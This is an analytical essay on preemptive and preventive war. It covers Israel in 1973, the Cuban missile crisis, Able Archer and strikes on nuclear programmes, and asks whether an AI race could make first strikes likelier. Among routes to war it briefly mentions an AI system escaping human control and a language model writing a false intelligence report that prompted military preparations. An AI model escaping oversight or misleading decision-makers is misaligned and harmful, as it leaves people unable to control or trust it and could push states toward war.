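In 1973, Israel had much better evidence of a coming attack than it had before the Six-Day War in 1967, and chose not to strike. Before dawn on 6 October, the head of its foreign intelligence service reported from London that a well-placed Egyptian source expected Egypt and Syria to attack that day. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, asked for permission to bomb Syria first and to call up most of the reserves. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, opposed the strike. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large mobilisation but rejected the strike, and told the American ambassador that Israel would not attack first. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two that afternoon.

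Meir decided against a first strike mainly because she expected Israel to need American help, and thought it might not get any if the world could say that Israel had started the war. The land Israel had captured in 1967 also made waiting less dangerous, because an Egyptian army that crossed the Suez Canal would still have the whole Sinai desert between it and Israel's old border. In terms of the calculation, p was close to 1 that morning, but Meir thought F was at least as high as S because of the American support Israel would lose by striking first.

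Uncertainty had mattered more in the preceding months. Egypt disguised its preparations as an exercise, similar to others it had held before. In the spring of 1973 Israel had gone on alert at considerable expense for an attack that did not come. Military intelligence had correctly doubted the danger then, which made its equally confident doubts in early October more persuasive. By the time the warning was good enough to justify a strike, Israel had only hours left to carry one out.

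One objection is that Israel learned in 1973 how dangerous waiting can be. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war, many of them in the first few days, when small garrisons faced much larger forces. If leaders learn from such experiences, past restraint may make future restraint less likely, and a base rate drawn from the whole period since 1816 would be misleading.

A first strike probably would not have saved Israel from most of those losses, though. Elazar was proposing to hit only Syria, so the Egyptian army would have crossed the canal anyway. Because of cloud over the Golan Heights, the air force had also given up on attacking the Syrian missile batteries near the front and planned to strike airfields deeper inside the country instead. When Israel attacked the batteries the next day in a hurriedly planned operation, it destroyed only one and lost six planes. Waiting also probably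 helped secure the American airlift of weapons that began on 14 October. Meir wrote in her memoirs that a strike might have saved lives at the start but that the airlift would not have followed, and she remained sure that she had been right to wait.

The official inquiry after the war, under the judge Shimon Agranat, mainly blamed the misreading of intelligence and the failure to call up reserves in time. Those are reasons to mobilise earlier, which a state can do without attacking anyone. (Mobilising can alarm the other side, of course, so this is not a perfectly safe lesson either.)

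Israel's later behaviour gives the objection some support. After Hamas's surprise attack in October 2023, Israel prepared a large preemptive strike on Hezbollah in Lebanon after receiving intelligence that its fighters were about to cross the border. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, American officials thought the intelligence unreliable, and President Joe Biden persuaded the Israeli government to call off the strike. In August 2024, when the evidence was better, Israel did strike before a Hezbollah salvo. Fear of another surprise seems to have made Israeli leaders more willing to attack, but in 2023 doubtful intelligence and dependence on the United States still held them back.

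The 1973 case is less reassuring about threats a country could not survive. Meir could accept the first blow because she expected Israel to recover from it. A leader who expected the first blow to be decisive might have struck first, even on weaker evidence of an coming attack.

### Cuba in 1962

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Most of President John F. Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing them. The attack would have been largely preventive, meant to destroy the missiles before they were ready, but the crisis also created the conditions for preemption. The United States put its bombers on a higher alert than at any other time in the Cold War, and each government had to consider that the other might fire first.

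Several of the restraints that scholars describe appear in the American records. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, compared a surprise air attack to Pearl Harbor. According to the Office of Net Assessment report, moral aversion of this kind was probably also the main reason the United States never exploited its early nuclear monopoly. General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air strike, told the president it was unlikely to destroy every known missile. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which allowed him to attack later if it failed and gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

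The clearest proposal for a preemptive nuclear attack came from Fidel Castro. On the night of 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within one to three days. He argued that if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, the Soviet Union should never let them be the first to use nuclear weapons. His argument is an example of Schelling's reciprocal fear. By the time Khrushchev replied on 30 October, he had agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He told Castro that a Soviet first strike would have started a thermonuclear world war, in which Cuba would have burned first.

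The theory predicts that a leader in Khrushchev's position would feel great pressure to fire early. The American nuclear force was many times larger than his, and an American first strike might have destroyed most of the Soviet weapons able to reach the United States. But waiting only risked destruction, which firing first would have made certain. Kennedy had the larger force but a similar reason for restraint, because even a very successful first strike might have left a few Soviet missiles to hit American cities.

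The Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence of caution further down the chain of command. On 27 October 1962, an American destroyer dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to one crew member, the submarine's exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his nuclear torpedo made ready, before the other officers calmed him. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing. If the account is right, Kennedy and Khrushchev's caution would not have been enough to prevent a nuclear attack, because neither knew one was being considered.

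### Able Archer in 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were very bad. Two years earlier the Soviet intelligence services had begun a worldwide programme, RYaN, to look for signs of a Western nuclear attack. The United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In late September sunlight on clouds had triggered a Soviet warning of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had reported it as a false alarm.

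During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert and loaded nuclear weapons onto some of their aircraft. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert level. The exercise ended on schedule.

How frightened Soviet leaders were is still disputed. According to the World Economic Forum's *Resilience, Peace and Security* (2018), Moscow had come to believe by the middle of 1983 that an American nuclear attack was in preparation. Much of the early evidence of this fear came from Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. A secret review by an American presidential advisory board in 1990 also concluded that the fear was probably real and that the United States might have unknowingly put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

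In May 1984, by contrast, American intelligence agencies had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war and that much of the alarm was propaganda against the new missiles. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of several former Warsaw Pact countries, argues that their military and intelligence services understood the Able Archer exercise well and that RYaN was still far from a working system. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the Soviet general staff at the time, later said he did not remember Able Archer by name.

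The more frightened Soviet leaders were, the more their restraint counts in favour of the sceptical view. If Miles is right, nobody at the top was close to a decision, and the case is little evidence of what people do when they expect to be attacked. If the 1990 review is right, some leaders feared an attack and waited anyway, but the outcome may also have depended on Perroots, who advised against an alert without knowing how worried the Soviets were. The surviving evidence is much stronger for anxiety in parts of the Soviet system than for leaders being about to launch missiles, so Able Archer is a less useful test of restraint than 1973 or 1962.

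### Six routes from AI to war

Four RAND researchers, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, apply this reasoning to AI in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025). They consider six routes from AI to war and conclude that none is likely to trigger a major war directly. They expect familiar restraints to keep working. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis management reduce the remaining risk. Preemption is not one of the six routes, but several of them could produce the fear or the opportunity that leads to it.

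AI might shift the balance of power so much that the stronger state sees a chance for conquest. Nuclear deterrence is the main obstacle to such a conquest. Better drones or a larger economy are of limited use against an enemy that can still destroy the attacker's cities, so the attacker would first need to be able to disarm its enemy.

The state that is falling behind might instead start a preventive war. It would face the same nuclear weapons, and it would have to accept the certain losses of war to stop a system that might not work or might not give its owner much power. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash find the probability of such a war low in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

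Machines might also make aggression more tempting by putting fewer soldiers at risk. Burdette and colleagues include this among their six routes, but having fewer soldiers at risk can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute and said that the expected deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In Ukraine, many people on both sides have died despite the heavy use of drones.

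If AI puts many people out of work or causes other upheaval, leaders might start a war abroad to distract from anger at home. The usual example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, but it gives leaders little reason to expect that such a war would keep them in power, since the military government lost and soon collapsed. Political scientists have looked for a general link between domestic trouble and foreign wars for decades, with mixed results.

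An AI system might attack by accident or escape human control. Past accidents suggest that governments can usually tolerate an accidental attack if they have time to find out what happened. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Restraint would have been much harder during a crisis or if the missile had been armed. Repeated attacks by an AI system would also be harder to excuse as an accident than a single missile.

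The remaining way AI might lead to a first strike is by giving leaders false or overly aggressive advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical, arguing that using nuclear weapons remains a political decision. It cites US law and the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, that humans should keep control of that decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin reply in effect that human control offers little protection if AI has already misled the human. They argue that existing systems could worsen leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information in a crisis.

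An incident in the spring of 2026 supports their concern. Drawing on CNN's reporting, Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. No war followed, and even a forced boarding might not have led to one. But the false report led to military preparations against a nuclear power even though people were supervising every step.

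The historical record is least reassuring about this route. In Betts's account, leaders hold back partly because they know they are unsure what the enemy is doing. A tool that turns weak evidence into a confident report could remove that doubt without improving the intelligence.

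## The view that AI would remove the causes of restraint

Leaders who held back in past crises did so for reasons that depended on their circumstances. In 1962 Khrushchev feared American retaliation, while Kennedy had almost two weeks to think and knew from satellite photographs roughly how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. In 1973 Meir was counting on Israel's ability to recover and on American support.

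Some writers on AI think it could change all of these circumstances. If they are right, the small number of preemptive wars since 1816 is weak evidence about the future, as a town's long record without floods is weak evidence of safety after the dam upstream is gone. They could be right even if leaders become no more aggressive and no less rational, and even if the sceptics are right about why past leaders waited.

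Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, puts this view most directly in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He thinks the usual arguments against preemptive war are weaker for AI. The Cold War became fairly stable only after strategists had spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and governments had invested in diplomacy and military contacts. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. If a government believed that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons, the pressure to strike first "could become overwhelming". Brundage uses "preemptive war" to mean an attack to stop a rival from getting an AI system that could do this, which Levy would call preventive. He expects AI to cause security crises of some kind, but gives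 no probability for a war.

In terms of the earlier rule, that p (the chance of an enemy attack) must exceed F/S (the harm from striking first divided by the harm from being struck first), five changes could make a strike look more attractive:

| Past condition | Change claimed | Effect on the decision | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy could retaliate | A first strike might disarm the enemy | Lowers F | Conjecture |
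| A loser could recover | The winner of an AI race might stay ahead for good | Raises S | Conjecture, though AI already helps with AI research |
| Leaders had hours or days | They might have only minutes | Leaves no time to check p | Changing, but missiles began the change |
| Each side could count the other's weapons | Nobody can count AI capability the same way | Makes p harder to judge | Already changed |
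| The attacker took the blame | A covert attack might have no clear culprit | Lowers F | Already true of some cyberattacks |

### Retaliation

In June 1990 the American and Soviet governments issued a joint statement on removing incentives for a nuclear first strike, partly by giving priority to forces that could survive one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this approach as their model of stability and argue that superintelligence could undermine that stability by making those forces vulnerable.

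Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee how such a change might arrive. Drawing on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, he warned that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His example was a system so good at finding weaknesses in enemy networks that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not retaliate with cyberattacks of its own. The phrase adapts an old term for an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear forces, but Mitre's version is much more modest, because a country that could no longer launch cyberattacks might still be able to launch its missiles.

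Mitre considered AGI plausible enough to plan for, but he did not say how likely the weapon was. That same year, he, Burdette and two other RAND researchers concluded that AI would probably not cause a major war. These positions are consistent, since a government can reasonably prepare for something it does not expect.

No public evidence shows that any state can disarm a nuclear rival with AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call such capabilities speculative and note that an attacker would have to meet many demanding technical conditions at once. Fearon, in an essay for the same collection as Brundage's, expects countermeasures such as decoys to defeat an attempt to disarm a rival this way.

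Conventional attacks near nuclear forces are less hypothetical. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, though Indian officers denied hitting a suspected storage site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it had no reason to think it was about to lose them all, so the episode is weak evidence of what a government would do if it expected to lose its whole arsenal.

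A disarming weapon would also affect the two sides of a race differently. Its owner could attack with little fear of retaliation, but a lagging state would have to attack before its rival finished the system. The rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons at that point, so F would be as high as ever for the lagging state. Katzke and Futerman recognise that the attack would have to come this early, and suggest that a government might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons. Their argument therefore depends less on the end of retaliation than on a belief that losing the race would be worse than risking retaliation.

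### The loser may never recover

A country that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can usually try to catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which an intelligence explosion would make catching up impossible, because even a small lead would keep growing until the leader could easily disarm its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent member of this school, has written that a lead of months could be decisive.

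*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) treats the idea most formally. It models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, knowing that it might cause a disaster for everyone. A much simpler version shows the main result. Suppose a system works with probability q, in which case it is worth V to whoever deploys it first, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms each player by D. Deploying first has an expected value of qV − (1 − q)D. Waiting while the rival deploys has an expected value of −(1 − q)D, because the player gains nothing if the system works and suffers the same disaster if it fails. Deploying is better by qV, however large D is.

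If q is one half, V is 10 and D is 100, the player that deploys has an expected payoff of −45 and the player that waits has one of −50. Both would be far better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers to deploy first. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

To preempt in this model means to deploy first, not to attack. The model matters for war because it undermines the idea that leaders will always step back from a large enough catastrophe. However, the size of the catastrophe, D, drops out only because the rival is going to deploy anyway. In the Cuban missile crisis, if one side waited, the other might wait too, and then there would be no catastrophe. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and cannot retaliate, which is a poor description of China or Russia today.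 One remedy Tan proposes is for the winner to share enough of the gains with the loser to remove the incentive to rush.

Real governments would also be less sure than Tan's players of what losing meant. Patell and Guest point out that a rival of the United States might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the Americans are on course to get one, or that they would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each of these three conditions an independent 50% chance, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. It might also expect to catch up later. But overwhelming power could change American intentions, so earlier promises might not reassure anyone.

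The permanent lead is still a conjecture, but one of its supposed causes is beginning to appear. According to the Arms Control Association, leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research". Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Faster research would not by itself make a lead permanent, because a rival could steal the results. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably protecting themselves against the most capable state hackers. If their security is still that poor, theft is a cheaper and safer option than war for a lagging government.

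### Less time to decide

Brundage's other scenario is a "flash war", which he compares to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on each side react to one another so quickly that they do serious harm before anyone understands what is happening. In past crises leaders had at least a little time to talk and work out what the other side intended, but in a flash war they might have none, or the conflict might already have gone too far by the time they could act. Brundage thinks even hotlines could be too slow, and he had seen no public evidence of much preparation for it.

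This view involves two kinds of time pressure. A leader may have only minutes to respond to an apparent attack, or a government may have only months to adjust to a change in the balance of power.

Leaders have long had only minutes to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. Since around 1960, a missile fired from the Soviet Union or Russia has been able to reach the United States in about half an hour. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that warning systems are already partly automated. The United States is now deciding how to use AI as it modernises its nuclear command systems.

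Observers disagree about how quickly this is happening. The Arms Control Association says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also treats the integration as under way, and warns that safeguards have not kept up. But *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon is putting most of its AI effort into planning, intelligence, operations and office work, and used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. For the United States at least, AI is probably speeding up conventional war sooner than nuclear decisions, though a conventional war can still become a nuclear one.

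The Arms Control Association considers the principle of human control over nuclear weapons necessary but insufficient, because nuclear powers have not agreed on what it means in practice or how to enforce it. Without such an agreement, a person who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation can still count as being in control.

The claim that military power could shift within months is more speculative. Companies often overtake one another that quickly, and Brundage takes this as a sign of what could happen between states. So far, no comparable change in military power has followed. Armies have to buy new systems, test them and train people to use them, which usually takes years.

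### Capabilities that nobody can count

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but there is no equivalent way to observe an AI system. In the same collection as Brundage, the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that the important progress is in data, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders cannot easily assess. Even insiders struggle, because tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, according to Rendall and colleagues.

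Kreps blames uncertainty for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, and thinks the most dangerous time will be a long, uncertain period before AGI. She concludes that fast progress would be safer than slow progress, as long as governments could see it happening. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal depends on openness that a fierce race would discourage.

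Some of the inputs to AI can still be counted. The most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few companies, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Brundage himself thinks inspectors could track them. A count of chips would show how much computing power a rival had, but not what its researchers had achieved with it.

Poor information also seems unlikely to make governments attack. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but satellites later showed that it had very few. The mistake contributed to an arms race, but neither side attacked. Uncertainty can even discourage an attack, because a government that doesn't know what its rival has cannot be confident of destroying it. For example, an attacker might destroy several data centres and then learn that a copy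 of the AI system was running elsewhere.

### Attacks without a clear culprit

Israel could not have bombed Syria in 1973 without everyone knowing who did it. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI project would have less visible options. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, notes that a large bombing raid would be obvious but cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations might remain covert. If nobody could prove who was responsible, the attacker might avoid both retaliation and the political consequences of aggression.

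*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several features of cyber conflict that fit this argument. Defenders find it hard to get warning, surprise matters a great deal, states can easily act through proxies, and cyberweapons are likely to be first-strike weapons. But the paper also reports that cyber conflict has not yet escalated beyond cyberspace.

Covert sabotage predates recent AI. According to Brookings' *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018), many people credit Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, with slowing the country's progress towards a nuclear weapon before anyone discovered it. AI may make such attacks easier, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons and faster decisions could also make it harder for great powers to deny involvement when they fight through proxies. Denial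 is also less plausible when few states have a motive. If a fire destroyed an American data centre during an AI race, American officials would have few suspects.

Deniable sabotage would not count as war in the historical data. Lindley's list includes only wars with more than a thousand battle casualties, and Stuxnet killed nobody. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the rarity of preemptive war about how often frightened states will sabotage each other. Widespread sabotage of AI projects also would not confirm the prediction of preemptive war. It might lead to war, or it might let governments act on their fears without going to war, and some writers hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent war.

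### How far its supporters go

Most people who make these arguments are less confident than the phrase "AI first strike" suggests. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters of racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if Chinese and Russian leaders believe it too, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and may go to war to stop it.

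Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to escape this danger. America's rivals might not have noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide how close it was to success, but this would be difficult because a large project uses so much power, equipment and staff. Or the rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

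The reasoning is good, but it depends on a decisive advantage that is assumed for the sake of argument, with no attempt to show that it is likely. A reader who doubts the advantage therefore need not accept the danger of war either. The war game adds only a little support, since its players do not have to live with the results of an attack.

Rendall and colleagues give more weight to the reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers who have never seen anything like it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to attack another over research that looks harmless. Still, they think a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself rapidly, and they point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba. They also worry about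 Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, because an AI race could turn the existing dispute over the island into a war.

Disbelief is an unusual source of restraint, because progress in AI could remove it without changing the military balance. There are signs that it is weakening. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a study that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of the AI company Google DeepMind with American state power. But leaders can believe that AI matters without believing that a rival's AI is worth a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues also see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

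### Earlier weapons that seemed to favour surprise

People have made similar predictions about other technologies. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned Parliament that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was to kill the enemy's civilians faster than the enemy killed Britain's. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued that a Soviet surprise attack might destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground. In the late 1970s many American analysts feared that accurate Soviet missiles could soon destroy most American missiles in their silos. Neither superpower launched a preemptive attack.

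More recently, the Washington think tank CNAS (2016) made much the same argument about digital networks. It said that if American forces came to depend on them, the United States might have to choose between suffering a crippling first strike and striking first to protect its networks. No known war has started that way in the ten years since. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it hacked a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, but it was not attacking out of fear for its own networks.

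These failed predictions are a good reason for caution about new ones, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because governments acted on some of the warnings. From 1960 the United States sent missiles to sea in submarines, and it soon put others in hardened silos and kept some bombers in the air at all times. Wohlstetter's fears may have failed to come true partly because people listened to him. Brundage's point about speed is therefore important, since a government could build submarines with five or ten years' warning but not with three months'.

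Aircraft did lead to a preemptive war once, in June 1967. When Israel attacked, the Egyptian air force was exposed on its runways and Egypt had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The clearest preemptive war on record therefore happened where one of the main conditions for restraint was missing, as this view would predict.

The view fits the period before nuclear weapons less well. From 1816 to 1945 no state could threaten the kind of retaliation that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and none could count its rivals' weapons from space. Many states feared their neighbours, but Reiter's list has only one preemptive war from those 130 years, and that one is disputed. So assured nuclear retaliation and good information cannot be the only things that kept preemption rare. There is much less precedent for defeats from which the loser might never recover, because most defeated great powers in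 that period survived and many later regained their strength. If AI did make defeat permanent, it would remove the chance of recovery that past leaders could usually take for granted.

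## The view that preventive war is the better comparison

A government that bombs a rival's data centres to keep it from building superintelligence is acting preventively by Levy's definitions. The better comparison for an AI race is therefore with the wars and raids that states began to stop a rival from growing stronger, rather than with the preemptive wars Reiter counted. There have been many more of these preventive attacks than preemptive wars.

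In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. He uses the term broadly, to include missile strikes, cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers. Someone can agree with him and still accept the sceptics' account of why leaders hold back in a crisis. Those leaders hoped the danger would pass, but a leader who expects his country's position to keep getting worse loses something by waiting even if the enemy never attacks.

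### Why the two sides cannot make a deal

War damages both sides, so there is usually a bargaining range, a set of peaceful settlements that both prefer to fighting. A rising state could therefore offer its worried neighbour concessions to avoid war. Fearon argues that fear of a rival's growth can still lead to war because the neighbour may have no reason to believe the rising state's promises. He calls this a commitment problem, meaning that a side cannot credibly promise not to use an advantage it has or will have. The political scientist Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

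Suppose two states dispute a province that yields an income of 100 a year, and they look two years ahead. If they fight this year, the war costs each of them 10 and the winner keeps both years' income. One state is declining and has an 80 percent chance of winning this year but only a 20 percent chance next year, when its rival will have a much better army.

Fighting now is worth 150 to the declining state (80 percent of 200, minus 10) and 30 to the rising one (20 percent of 200, minus 10). In peace they would have 200 to share, so some deals are better for both than war. For instance, the declining state might take all 100 this year and 60 next year, and leave its rival the other 40.

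But next year the rising state could expect 70 from a war (80 percent of 100, minus 10), so it would not settle for 40. That leaves the declining state at most 30 next year. Even if it got the whole 100 this year, its total would be only 130, so it attacks now for an expected 150. Both states end up 10 worse off than under the deal, although neither misjudged the other's strength.

In Powell's analysis, this leads to war only when power shifts far and fast relative to what a war would destroy. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 70 percent, it could get at least 60 next year by being ready to fight. Added to this year's 100, that makes 160, which is better than war. Doubt about the shift can also make peace the better choice. If the declining state thought there was only a one in four chance that its rival would get the better army, peace would give it at least 155 on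 average.

A more destructive war also changes the result. If each side lost 100 in the fighting, an attack would be worth only 60 to the declining state, less than the 100 it could have this year in peace. This is roughly how nuclear weapons discourage preventive war. But if the province yields 100 a year for twenty years and the loss of power is permanent, attacking now is worth 1,500 even after subtracting the 100 lost in the fighting, while peace is worth 580 at most.

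People who apply this theory to AI tend to think the commitment problem is unusually severe. Ordinary treaties hold partly because a state that breaks one loses trade and allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could by definition ignore such penalties, so its rivals would have little reason to trust its earlier promises. They might not mind another state having superintelligence if they could be sure of their safety and a share of the wealth. Several writers have looked for ways to provide that assurance, but without it, even a very risky war could look better than relying on a rival's goodwill.

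However, the example assumes that a war permanently solves the problem. An attack on a few data centres might delay the rival by only a year, and give it a reason to later use its new power against the attacker.

### How common preventive war has been

Historians have found preventive motives in many wars. A. J. P. Taylor wrote in *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954) that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. The historian Paul Schroeder called preventive war a normal and even common tool of statecraft. According to Levy, historians have traced preventive reasoning in wars over nearly three thousand years. RAND's consensus list has seven preventive wars between major powers since 1816, more than twice Reiter's total for preemptive wars between states of any size. Lindley's combined count is higher still.

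Taylor's claim is too sweeping. In 1859 France and the Italian kingdom of Piedmont set out to drive Austria from northern Italy, and the war that followed counts as preventive only if one considers why Austria attacked first. Schroeder's definition is also broad, because it includes wars to rescue an international order that seems about to break down. Levy thinks this puts too many different things under one name.

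Even in the standard examples, it is hard to say how much the preventive motive mattered. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Trans-Siberian Railway was nearly finished, and Russia was expanding its Pacific fleet and fortifying Port Arthur in Manchuria. Levy reports that Japanese leaders feared all three developments. But Japan and Russia were also competing for control of Korea and Manchuria, and Japan would have had much less to fear from the railway if it hadn't had ambitions there.

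Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 has a similar problem. Dale Copeland, a political scientist who studies preventive war, explains it by Japan's fear of economic and military decline as trade restrictions cut it off from oil and other resources. But the United States had imposed the most damaging restrictions in response to Japan's conquests in Asia, so Japan's decline was partly a result of its own expansion.

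Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 after Egypt had arranged to buy a large quantity of Czech weapons. Levy thinks fear of those weapons may have been necessary for the war, but other conditions were necessary too, so he considers it misleading to call the whole war preventive. An AI race between the United States and China would raise the same difficulty. They already disagree about Taiwan, and if they went to war over the island while one of them was pulling ahead in AI, historians would probably disagree about whether Taiwan or AI had mattered more.

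The number of preventive wars is also a poor measure of how dangerous a shift in power is. Countries rise and decline often, and most of these changes pass without a war. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century. A list of wars leaves out these cases, so it can show that fear of decline was present in many wars but not how often that fear leads to war.

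Levy expects a preventive attack to be more likely if the shift in power is large, fast and permanent. British leaders, for example, appeased Germany in the 1930s largely because they thought its military lead would be temporary. Preventive war is also more likely when two states are far ahead of everyone else, because the declining one has fewer allies to turn to and less reason to worry that a third power will profit from the fighting. A state also has more reason to attack if it expects its rival to use its new strength for war or blackmail.

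An AI race would meet several of these conditions if the boldest forecasts are right. The United States and China are well ahead of other countries, and the predicted shift would be very fast and perhaps irreversible. But its military effect would be hard to estimate, because nobody has seen what superintelligence would do for an army. Japanese leaders in 1904, by contrast, could follow the construction of the railway and had a good idea of how many troops it would carry.

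Domestic politics could push leaders either way. Levy notes that elected leaders suffer the political damage from a war they start now but can leave the harm from waiting to their successors. Psychologists have found that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so a leader who sees his country declining may gamble more readily than one whose country is secure.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

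Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest parallel to an attack on an AI project, because in both cases the attacker fears a technology that its rival has not finished developing. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons.

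Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, countries that they had fought before, that were highly autocratic, or whose foreign policy interests were very different from their own. States that felt sufficiently threatened were also willing to accept serious consequences. Some of these results depended on how the statistics were set up. The main analysis also counts serious plans to attack as well as actual attacks, so it is better evidence of which countries governments consider attacking than of when they will attack.

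The best-known cases since 1945 look like this:

| Target | Possible attacker | Decision | Target's nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | No attack | None until August 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | No attack | None until October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | No attack | A small arsenal |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Attack | None |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | No attack | Possibly one or two |
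| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Attack | None |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Attack | None |

The raids on Iraq and Syria did Israel very little harm. In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had built in secret. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. The United States had declined to bomb the reactor, partly because its intelligence agencies had little confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme.

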